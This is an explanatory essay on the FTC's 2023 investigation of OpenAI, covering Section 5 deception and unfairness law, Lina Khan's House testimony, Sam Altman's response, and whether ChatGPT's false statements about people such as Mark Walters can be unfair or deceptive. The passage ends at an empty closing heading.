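# The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI and the reactions to it

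## What the FTC asked OpenAI, and the law behind it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, antitrust law. In the summer of 2023 it was investigating OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. The inquiry covered OpenAI's handling of personal data and the harm ChatGPT might do to people by producing false statements about them. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, called the inquiry a first for generative AI products.

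The public learned of the inquiry on 13 July 2023, when the Washington Post published a partly redacted copy of the FTC's 20-page demand for records. The FTC had sent the demand to OpenAI that week, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023), which called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat the company had yet faced. An FTC spokesperson had no comment (Fortune, 2023), but a person familiar with the matter confirmed the investigation, according to Michigan Public's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (2023). There is little doubt that the document is genuine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the leak and promised to cooperate, according to Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). In September, Senator Ted Cruz cited the demand as the FTC's own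 in a letter to the agency's chair, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published.

### Civil investigative demands

The document was a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information that an agency issues before any lawsuit. The FTC's consumer protection staff must use these demands, rather than ordinary subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices (FTC, 2025). Like a subpoena, a civil investigative demand can compel a company to hand over existing documents or to testify. It can also require written answers to questions, which is why much of the one sent to OpenAI ("the demand") reads like a questionnaire. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a law firm's summary, counts 49 questions, most of them in several parts, and requests for 17 classes of documents.

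According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tips For Managing the Response to an FTC Civil Investigative Demand*, the recipient of a demand has 14 days to meet the agency's staff, 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw it, and usually 30 days to produce everything requested. The full Commission rules on any objection. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand.

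The FTC can investigate and issue these demands without evidence that anyone has broken the law. The statute on these demands, in the text given by Counsel Stack, defines an investigation as an inquiry "for the purpose of ascertaining whether" a person has engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC needs "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred or is occurring only when it moves from investigating to suing. Loeb & Loeb's *How the Recent Investigation of OpenAI ChatGPT Will Impact Its Users* (2023) reminded clients that the FTC had filed no charges and that OpenAI had admitted no wrongdoing. Many FTC investigations end without any action.

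The FTC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), describe its investigations as "generally nonpublic". The agency may confirm one if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, or if the Commission decides that the public interest warrants it. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* called the leak extraordinary because outsiders rarely learn of a consumer protection investigation before the FTC closes it or sues. The FTC sometimes publishes a letter when it closes a case, but it may also drop an investigation without any public record.

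### The two tests in Section 5

The FTC was looking for violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act. The section, codified at *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". (It also forbids unfair methods of competition, an antitrust matter that was not part of the demand.) Congress chose general words because any list of forbidden practices would soon have gone out of date. The agency and the courts have defined those words case by case. "Unfair" and "deceptive" now have separate tests, and a practice that fails either one is illegal.

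The test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress over the dissent of two commissioners. It has three elements:

- There must be a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC need not show that it misled anyone in fact.
- The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A seller of Danish pastry is not liable because a few people suppose that all of it comes from Denmark. If the seller aims at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond.
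- The point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or how they use the product. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, and often presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its safety or whether it works.

The FTC takes warnings into account when it decides whether a claim is deceptive. It considers how clear the claim is, how conspicuous any qualification is and how familiar the public is with the product. But it also holds that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages", and that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. This part of the policy matters for any company that sells a chatbot with a notice that its answers may be wrong.

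A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Since 1994, subsection (n) of the statute has barred the FTC from calling a practice unfair unless it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. Congress took the test from a 1980 letter in which the FTC explained to two senators how it understood its own power. The letter remains the fullest account of what each condition means.

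According to the letter, an injury must be more than trivial or speculative. It is usually a loss of money, but unwarranted risks to health or safety can also qualify, as can a small harm to a great many people. Distress and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", although under a footnote emotional effects might count in an extreme case where tangible injury is clear. The passage does not mention damage to reputation, and it is not obvious how to classify it. A false accusation that leads to someone losing a job causes a financial injury, while one that only humiliates is closer to a subjective harm.

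When weighing benefits, the FTC said it would consider the harm a remedy might do, including burdens on the flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate, as well as the harm from the practice itself. On avoidable injury, it started from the view that consumers can protect themselves by shopping around, and that the agency should step in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. It conceded that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test products or by suing for damages, but noted that doing so may cost more than an individual can afford.

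### Remedies for a first violation

Mintz told its clients that the inquiry might end in fines or a consent decree. Fines are unlikely for a first offence, because Section 5 does not by itself impose them. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company violates an existing FTC order against it, knowingly breaks one of the agency's formal trade rules, or engages in a practice it knows the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts every year for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

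The FTC can initially obtain an order to stop the conduct. It can bring a case before an administrative law judge, with an appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals, or it can ask a district court directly for an injunction. Companies often settle by signing a consent order without admitting liability, but any later breach of that order carries penalties. Even without a fine, an order can set a company back considerably. Mintz notes that the FTC pioneered "algorithmic disgorgement", which requires a company to delete models it built with improperly obtained data.

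Compensation for consumers is harder to obtain. Alston & Bird point out that the FTC said in its demand that it would consider whether to seek monetary relief. But the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency cannot recover money through its power to seek injunctions. To recover money for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC must first win a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

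### The questions about false statements

The FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and whether it had acted unfairly or deceptively in ways that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". According to Gizmodo's *The Feds Are Investigating ChatGPT’s Hallucination Problem*, the requests went back to 1 June 2020. They therefore covered nearly all of the time OpenAI had been selling language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it.

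Some of the questions concerned what OpenAI had told its customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a note by a law firm with an advertising practice, described this focus as particularly striking. The FTC asked for every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure of their limitations, and an account of how OpenAI had marketed them to businesses. The Decoder's *FTC investigates OpenAI for ChatGPT spreading misinformation about individuals* reported that the FTC also wanted any research into how well consumers understood the products, including how aware they were that ChatGPT can produce false information. These requests closely follow the deception test. If OpenAI had promised more accuracy than it delivered, and its own surveys showed that users believed the promise, the FTC would have had the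 basis for an ordinary advertising case.

The more unusual questions were about what the models produce about people. In the central one, the FTC told OpenAI to describe in detail how far it had acted to reduce the risk that its products would generate "statements about real individuals that are false, misleading, or disparaging". PYMNTS's *FTC Investigates OpenAI Over Role in Spreading AI-Generated Misinformation* gives the fullest version of this question. The FTC also asked how OpenAI tested for such statements and whether it had procedures for keeping them out of its products' answers. It asked how OpenAI decided that someone was a "public figure", and whether the decision changed how the model treated that person. In the United States, public figures must prove more than private citizens to win a defamation suit, so a company worried about such suits might naturally make this distinction,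 but the published summaries do not give the FTC's reason for asking.

Two cases from that spring show the kind of statement at issue. According to EM360Tech, ChatGPT falsely accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The accusation was not based on any real event. ChatGPT also said that Brian Hood, the mayor of a rural shire in the Australian state of Victoria, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. The scandal was real, but Hood had reported the bribery to the authorities and was never charged. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, and Mark Walters, an American radio host, did sue the company in June over a different falsehood.

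Errors of this sort, in which a language model states something false as fact, are called hallucinations. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card", a document on the risks of its new GPT-4 model, which listed hallucinations among its "safety challenges", along with disinformation, weapons, cyberattacks and users' overreliance on plausible but wrong answers. The FTC used this list to ask for complaints about specific instances of each challenge. It separately requested detailed descriptions of all complaints about "false, misleading, disparaging or harmful" statements about people, according to Benesch, another law firm. ArentFox Schiff thought the answers would educate an agency that was new to the technology, and might supply evidence if they contradicted OpenAI's public statements or revealed harm within the meaning of Section 5. The firm connected the questions about individuals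 with the unfairness test, and said it is easy to think of hallucinations that would not violate the law.

Mintz did not consider reputational harm a new subject for the FTC, and cited a 2002 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly for disclosing an email list of more than six hundred people who used Prozac. The precedent is loose because Lilly had exposed a true and private fact about its own customers. The statements about Turley and Hood were false, and could harm them even if they were not OpenAI customers.

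### The questions about data, and the exposure of March 2023

CIO Dive reported that the FTC asked what data OpenAI had used to train each model since mid-2020, and how it had obtained and vetted that data. The agency also asked whether OpenAI had scraped the text from public websites or bought it from others, and what it did to remove personal information before training. ArentFox Schiff suspected that these questions reflected a theory that people who post on a social network disclose information for one purpose, and that a company that trains a language model on it is using it for another. If the FTC had adopted that theory, it would have affected every developer that trains on text from the web.

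The questions about users' own data were more conventional, covering what OpenAI collected, how long it kept the data, and whether people could opt out or have their information deleted. ArentFox Schiff expected the FTC to look for broken promises, such as a deletion option that did not work as described, rather than try to create new privacy rights. On security, the agency asked about "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes text that leads a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and about the outside software that developers connect to OpenAI's models.

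It also asked about a specific incident on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users other people's information. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch user information from a temporary store through a pool of shared connections. Each connection worked as a pair of queues, one for requests and one for replies. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the type the server expected, and one user received another's information. The fault did little damage until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI changed its server in a way that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

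Some users saw the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but never full card numbers. Some were in confirmation emails sent to the wrong people, and some appeared when subscribers opened their account management page. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the fault, notified the affected users and apologised.

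ArentFox Schiff and Alston & Bird both date this incident to March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed. Logan gives the correct year. Since the two firms made the same mistake independently, it may come from the demand.

The FTC had already brought scores of cases over poor protection of personal information, as ArentFox Schiff noted. In its post, OpenAI gave the share of subscribers whose payment details were at risk, but described the number whose data anyone had actually seen only as "extremely low". In its demand, the FTC asked how many users were affected, what categories of information were exposed and what the company had done in response.

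## What Khan, House Republicans and Sam Altman said in July 2023

On the day the demand became public, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, was already due to testify before the House Judiciary Committee. Khan, a legal scholar who became known as a student for a 2017 paper on Amazon's market power, had led the agency since June 2021. The committee's Republican majority had been investigating her for months. O'Brien and Jalonick reported for the Associated Press (AP) that it subpoenaed her in April after concluding that the FTC had pursued Elon Musk for political reasons.

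The House Judiciary Committee's hearing on 13 July lasted nearly five hours, according to the official transcript, *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023). Most questions concerned mergers, Twitter and Khan's refusal to step aside from a case involving Meta, Facebook's parent company. Only one member, Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, asked about OpenAI.

### Bishop's questions about the demand

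Bishop said news of the demand had come out "just this morning" and asked whether Khan was familiar with it. She replied that the matter involved nonpublic information, but that if the press had reported it, "it may be accurate". She did not confirm the investigation any more directly. Bishop said that the document was on Twitter and that the FTC seemed to be asking whether ChatGPT would generate statements about people. He wanted to know what authority the agency had to ask that.

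Answering "as a general matter", Khan said companies were feeding ChatGPT and similar services a huge amount of data with no checks on what kind. She said the FTC had heard reports of one person's sensitive information appearing in response to another person's query. It had also heard about "libel, defamatory statements, flatly untrue things", which she called "the type of fraud and deception that we are concerned about".

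Bishop objected that defamation is an issue of state law and asked whether the FTC was relying on the FTC Act. Khan conceded the point about defamation, saying it was "absolutely true that we don't directly address those things". She said the agency looked instead for substantial injury, and that injury "can look like all sorts of things".

Khan had moved from the deception test to the unfairness test. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI was likely to mislead consumers. Substantial injury is one of the unfairness test's three conditions, and a person could in principle suffer it from a false accusation without ever having used ChatGPT. Khan did not mention the other two conditions or explain how a false sentence about one person deceives another. She was answering without notice, in a five-minute slot, about an investigation she could not discuss, so her answer is weak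 evidence of the legal theory the FTC's staff had in mind.

Bishop then read out the main clause of Section 5 and remarked that it was "not really very detailed". He turned to a rule the FTC had proposed under the same section, which would ban most noncompete agreements. These agreements stop workers from leaving for a competitor. Bishop, who had litigated them for 30 years, said the rule would displace the law of every state at once. He said some 30,000 state judges and 7,558 state legislators had helped make that law, but a bare majority of the FTC's commissioners could replace it. He asked whether Congress should be concerned about how much power Khan held.

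Khan replied that Congress had given the FTC its authority, and that anyone affected by a new rule could comment on it beforehand and challenge it in court. Bishop asked, "You get to say what is unfair, right?" She answered that the legislators who passed the FTC Act had considered listing the forbidden practices but decided businesses would find ways around any list.

Bishop's worry about a bare majority applies less directly to OpenAI, because the FTC's demand requires one company to answer questions, while the noncompete rule would bind employers across the country. The safeguards Khan described also differ from those available to a company under investigation, which can object to the demand and contest any case the FTC later brings. Neither Khan nor Bishop mentioned that Congress had limited what the FTC may call an unfair practice in 1994. For ChatGPT, that limit would have been a better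 answer to Bishop's last question, although it does not govern unfair methods of competition, the basis of the noncompete rule.

Becca Balint, a Vermont Democrat, spoke next and also asked about generative AI, but only about its effect on competition. Khan told her that new technologies can displace established companies, but that generative AI needs so much computing power and data that it may favour the largest companies.

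Two news agencies misreported these events. AFP's *US regulator investigating ChatGPT over bad content* (2023) quoted Khan's remarks about libel, but wrongly placed the hearing on Wednesday and said that she "did not mention the investigation". She was answering a direct question about it, though she would not confirm it. Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, a story written with the AP, reported that the news broke "just hours after" the hearing, but Bishop could not have asked his question at the hearing unless the news was already out.

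### The wider Republican case

The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, opened the hearing by accusing Khan of burdening companies with "vague and costly demands" that led to nothing. His main example was Twitter. Jordan said that after Musk bought the company in October 2022, the FTC sent it 12 letters in 10 weeks with more than 350 requests, including requests for every internal communication about Musk and the names of journalists to whom Twitter had given access. Jordan also quoted testimony from David Roque, a partner at Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that was supposed to assess Twitter's privacy programme independently. Roque said that before the firm began its work, FTC staff had conveyed what results they expected.

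Khan said she was not familiar with Roque's testimony, which Twitter had just filed in court. She defended the requests by saying that Twitter was under an FTC order, issued in 2011 and revised in 2022, because it had failed to protect users' data. The order restricted the sharing of personal information, and FTC staff had read press reports that Twitter was giving outsiders access to its records. When Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, later raised the naming of journalists, she called the criticism "good feedback".

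The FTC had no such order against OpenAI, so it could not justify its questions as a check on whether the company was complying with a settlement. Jordan's complaint about the burden applies more easily to the OpenAI investigation, given the length of the FTC's demand, though he did not make the comparison himself.

Nathaniel Moran of Texas complained that companies could not tell what the law required. He quoted a 1984 federal appeals court ruling that the FTC must define unfair conduct well enough for businesses to have "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". Moran was talking about competition, and Khan replied that the agency's competition policy reflected decades of case law. The complaint would have been stronger coming from an AI developer, because there was no comparable body of cases on what a chatbot may say about people.

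Tom McClintock of California asked what part the government should play in deciding what counts as misinformation or hate speech. "We are not involved with that," Khan said. She said the FTC was concerned with deceptive advertising, such as a company claiming that goods made in China were made in America. Jordan pressed her further. He read out a sentence from a law review article in which Khan had written that companies such as Twitter "disserve their users by facilitating the spread of disinformation", and asked several times who decides what disinformation is. A federal judge in Louisiana had found the week before that the government was pressing technology companies to censor posts, and Jordan stressed that nearly all the suppressed speech was conservative. Khan had not read the ruling, which she said did not concern the FTC. She limited her answers to fraud and deception, for which there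 is a legal standard, and argued that more competition would spread decisions about speech more widely.

Khan's answer to McClintock covers the FTC's demand for OpenAI's advertisements and claims about accuracy, but not its questions about disinformation or the models' output about people. Senator Ted Cruz objected to the disinformation questions in his September letter to Khan, which the Senate Commerce Committee published.

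Khan could have distinguished ChatGPT from Twitter, which McClintock had mentioned. Users write Twitter's posts, but ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own product, and an agency could reasonably ask whether a product is defective without claiming to judge what citizens say to each other. Khan did not draw this distinction. Later in the hearing, she told Bishop that "flatly untrue things" from chatbots were a form of deception that concerned the FTC.

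Soon after Bishop, Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked about the phrase "substantial injury". He read from the FTC's strategic plan, which counts "unwarranted health, safety, and privacy risks" as injuries along with loss of money, and said this looked like an expansion of the agency's work. Khan replied that the statute does not define the phrase. She said the FTC had for years read it to include some harms to "wellness and safety and health", and that courts had agreed. Bentz asked her to send him the cases and moved on to antitrust. The FTC's 1980 letter to the Senate supports Khan's answer on health and safety, since it covers both. Neither she nor Bentz mentioned harm to reputation, which the FTC had singled out in its demand to OpenAI.

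### Republican allies and the Democrats' defence

Some Republicans supported parts of Khan's work. Ken Buck of Colorado defended her over the Meta case, said that large technology companies had spent $250 million to defeat bills he favoured, and invited her to explain why antitrust law needed updating. Gaetz praised the FTC's privacy cases against Ring, a maker of home cameras, and Kochava, a data broker. A Ring employee had watched thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms, and the FTC accused Kochava of selling location data that could reveal where people went to church. Gaetz said he hoped the FTC would help Congress change existing law if it was too weak to stop such companies. Jordan said he was already working on the problem of data brokers with Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state.

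The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech worries remain bipartisan, but views on FTC’s Lina Khan aren’t* (2023) lists the need for stronger privacy protection among several points of bipartisan agreement. The FTC's questions about OpenAI's handling of personal data therefore had a better chance of Republican support than its questions about false statements, the only part of the demand that Bishop singled out.

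Democrats mostly defended Khan's record in general, and none mentioned the demand to OpenAI. Jerrold Nadler of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that the FTC had returned more than $430 million to consumers under her leadership, and that Twitter's privacy troubles began a decade before Musk bought it. Glenn Ivey of Maryland answered the complaint about excessive demands by reading one of the committee's own, a May request to the Justice Department for all its communications with the tax authorities about any joint investigation.

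The Republicans' objections could affect the FTC's budget. Khan wanted another $160 million, but Ben Cline of Virginia told her that the House Appropriations Committee was considering a 25 percent cut that day.

### Altman's posts

Altman replied the same day in a series of short Twitter posts, quoted in The Hill's *ChatGPT chief pledges to work with FTC as federal probe begins*. He first called it "very disappointing" that the FTC's request had started with a leak, and said this did "not help build trust". He had some reason to complain, since the FTC normally keeps its investigations private. He did not say who had leaked the document, and the leak was irrelevant to the questions in it.

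Altman added that OpenAI would "of course" work with the FTC. The demand was compulsory, but the company could have asked the agency to withdraw it, and his friendly tone suggested that it would not. He also said he was "confident we follow the law". He gave no legal argument for this, which is unsurprising in a chief executive's tweet during an open investigation.

Altman said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, built on years of safety research, and that the company had spent more than six months after the initial training making it "safer and more aligned" before release. This is relevant to the FTC's questions about how OpenAI tested its models and reduced their risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) gives a similar period and reports that, in the company's internal tests, the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual responses.

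That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-3.5 was right. If it gave factual answers half the time, a 40% improvement would bring GPT-4 to 70%, and three answers in ten would still be wrong. The figure also covers factual answers in general, while the FTC asked specifically about statements that could harm real people, and asked about earlier models too, including the one that ChatGPT launched with. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to AI safety* that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it also needed to learn from real-world use. That is a sensible reason to release a product in stages, but it also means that the public may encounter some errors first.

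On privacy, Altman wrote that OpenAI protects its users and designs its systems "to learn about the world, not private individuals". He did not mention the fault in March that had exposed some subscribers' payment details, or say where the company got its training data. According to Quartz, OpenAI did not disclose its data sources, citing competition and safety. Altman's posts also did not address false statements about people, which a model can produce even when it has learned little about them. Mark Walters, the radio host who had sued OpenAI in June, complained that ChatGPT had falsely stated that he was accused of defrauding a non-profit organisation and embezzling its funds.

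Altman did say that OpenAI was "transparent about the limitations of our technology, especially when we fall short". This was the closest he came to addressing the deception test, since a company that clearly warns its customers about errors is less likely to mislead them. The FTC had asked OpenAI for the evidence that would test this claim, including any research into what consumers understood. Warning users would do little for someone like Walters, who complained about what ChatGPT had told another person.

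Altman's last argument was that OpenAI's "capped-profits structure" means "we aren't incentivized to make unlimited returns". OpenAI created this structure in 2019 to attract private investment without abandoning its mission, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI Restructures as a For-Profit Organization*. It limited what investors could earn from the company's commercial arm, which a nonprofit controlled. A cap might reduce the pressure to release products too early, but it is not a defence under Section 5, because a company with capped profits can still mislead or injure consumers.

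OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that the commercial arm had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time and will grow if the company reaches a set valuation, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Investors had pressed for a new structure, and eWeek reports that the Japanese group SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old one.

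## Whether a chatbot's false statements about people can be unfair or deceptive

Khan and Bishop had only a few minutes to argue about whether Section 5 covers what a chatbot writes about people. Two advocacy groups argued for FTC action at much greater length, and OpenAI's defenders and the agency's critics published replies.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group, made the fullest early argument in its complaint *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023). On 30 March 2023, the group asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. It wrote that the FTC should understand a model's false outputs, often called "misinformation" or "hallucinations", as "deception". It took the idea from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had suggested the word for cases where a language model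 causes a false belief in a user. It also quoted OpenAI's system card, in which the company warned that GPT-4's authoritative tone could make its errors more convincing than those of earlier models.

CAIDP relied on guidance that FTC staff had published that year. In February the staff called false or unsubstantiated claims about what an AI product can do "our bread and butter". In March they wrote that "merely warning your customers about misuse" was hardly enough to deter bad actors, and that companies should build in lasting safeguards. The February guidance is about advertising and the March passage is about people who use AI to deceive others, so neither deals with a user who asks an honest question and gets a false answer.

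CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July, three days before the demand became public. *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP's own summary of the case, lists investigations of OpenAI in Italy, Canada, France and several other countries. Those investigations put pressure on the FTC but are poor evidence about Section 5, because foreign regulators apply different laws. CAIDP's claim that the demand "closely traces" its concerns is fair for broad subjects such as privacy and safety. But its section on deception did not discuss false accusations against real people, so the FTC probably got its most contested questions elsewhere.

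In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington, filed a complaint that relied more on the unfairness test. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) argued that OpenAI trained its models on web text without properly checking its accuracy, that this made false answers more likely, and that consumers could not avoid the harm. EPIC also considered it deceptive to release products that OpenAI "knows will mislead consumers".

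### The objections

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, said the FTC clearly had oversight of data security and misrepresentation. But he doubted that it could "police defamation or the contents of ChatGPT's results" (Zakrzewski, 2023, *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers*).

The next day, the Wall Street Journal published an editorial titled "Lina Khan's Artificial Intelligence". According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the editors asked whether the FTC's standard would also apply to what the New York Times or ProPublica "write about certain people", and argued that AI regulation was a matter for Congress. The blog noted that the FTC's questions about privacy and security had not drawn the same accusations of overreach.

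Senator Ted Cruz objected to more of the demand in a September letter to Khan, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He agreed that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that AI code "has no inherent ability to violate" Section 5 apart from what a consumer does with it. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally pursued the harm from a product's use rather than its design, and compared its approach here to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He thought that checking training data for bias or misinformation would lead the FTC to police protected speech. He also accused the agency of asking OpenAI to "snitch on users" who had found ways around ChatGPT's filters.

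In a letter, Cruz asked Khan for the evidence that had given the FTC "reason to believe" OpenAI had violated Section 5. The FTC needs reason to believe the law was violated to sue, but not to investigate. Earlier in the letter, Cruz gave a looser standard for issuing a demand, which requires only reason to believe that a company has relevant evidence.

### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

The lawsuit by the radio host Mark Walters is a useful test of these arguments because its facts are well documented. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. The complaint came from a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. According to Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*, ChatGPT answered that one of the plaintiffs, Alan Gottlieb,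 was suing Walters for embezzling from the foundation while he was its treasurer and chief financial officer. It also gave details of how Walters had supposedly falsified bank statements to hide the theft. Walters had never held either post and was not a party to the foundation's lawsuit.

ChatGPT also produced what looked like a court document, with an invented case number. Walters said in California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* that Riehl called Gottlieb because the document looked official. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

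On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he had no damages to recover, any one of which would have defeated his claim. Goldman quotes her reasons at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason was applying defamation law, and a state trial court cannot bind the FTC, but several of her findings concern facts that would also matter under Section 5.

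### OpenAI's claims and ChatGPT's answers

The FTC could argue that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT's accuracy, or that ChatGPT's false answers are themselves deceptive. The FTC's power over false claims about a product is hardly disputed, and Kovacevich expressly accepted it. In a case about such claims, the answer about Walters would be evidence that ChatGPT did not work as OpenAI had promised. The FTC would have to find a promise that OpenAI had broken, but it would not have to show that anyone thought less of Walters.

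CAIDP's theory that the output itself is deception is harder to fit into the legal test. The test does not require intent to mislead, which favors the theory, but it does require materiality, and a false sentence about Walters's conduct does not describe anything OpenAI sells. A chatbot's general accuracy is obviously material to someone using it for research, but that argument rests on what OpenAI had claimed about accuracy rather than on the output itself.

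A narrower argument might avoid this problem by claiming that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl gave a false impression of what the product could do, which is an ordinary subject for a deception case. Riehl asked for a summary of a particular document, and the answer implied that ChatGPT had read it. It evidently had not, and according to Goldman its training data ended before the foundation filed the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that Riehl had reason to doubt the answer. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags".

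EPIC argued that OpenAI acted deceptively by releasing a product that would mislead people. Walters's lawyer made a similar argument in Georgia, saying that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, she wrote, no developer could operate a large language model, however much care it took. The FTC does not have to prove negligence, so that part of her answer does not apply to Section 5. But her practical objection also applies to EPIC's theory, since every developer knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods.

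Cruz's distinction between use and design helps OpenAI little here. A phone transmits whatever its owner says, but ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters in response to an ordinary request. The FTC's data security cases also often concern how a company built its systems.

Cruz also objected to an article in which Khan had proposed going after "upstream firms" whose tools enable scammers. EPIC later relied on an established theory of this kind, under which a company violates Section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive. EPIC cited a 2019 FTC complaint against the retailer Office Depot, among others. The theory might apply if another business built a misleading chatbot on OpenAI's model, but Riehl was using OpenAI's own product.

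### Whether warnings are enough

OpenAI told the Georgia court that a notice directly below ChatGPT's text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Its terms of use also required users to verify what ChatGPT wrote and take "ultimate responsibility" for it. Cason held that a user like Riehl, who had seen these warnings repeatedly and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", would not have believed the answer without trying to check it.

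Goldman, a law professor who thought Walters should never have sued, said that if such warnings are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is "moot". An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defended the outcome because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them.

CAIDP had argued that it was "unconscionable" to sell a product with so many known risks and disclaim responsibility for them. EPIC objected that "general disclaimers" do not excuse a company that makes no effort to stop particular answers from misleading people. But OpenAI did make some effort to reduce errors. Its expert described this work in Walters's Georgia case, and Walters offered no evidence against it.

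Under FTC policy, pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. OpenAI's notice was better than most, since it was short, visible and specifically mentioned people. But the Georgia ruling is a poor guide to which reader matters under Section 5, because Cason asked what a reader in Riehl's position would believe, and Riehl was an experienced user with inside knowledge of the foundation. The FTC would consider a reasonable member of ChatGPT's general audience, many of whom had probably never noticed a fabrication in its answers. The user research the FTC had requested would be better evidence on this point than Riehl's testimony.

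Warnings may also lose their effect as the technology improves. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people come to rely on AI at work, courts may find it harder to assume that they do not take its answers as fact, despite any disclaimers.

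According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI took its argument about warnings as far as suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be statements of fact. Yet in 2023 the company was also promoting GPT-4 as more factual than its predecessor. A company that promotes a product that way will have trouble persuading the FTC that no reasonable customer would take the answers as factual.

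### Harm to people outside the conversation

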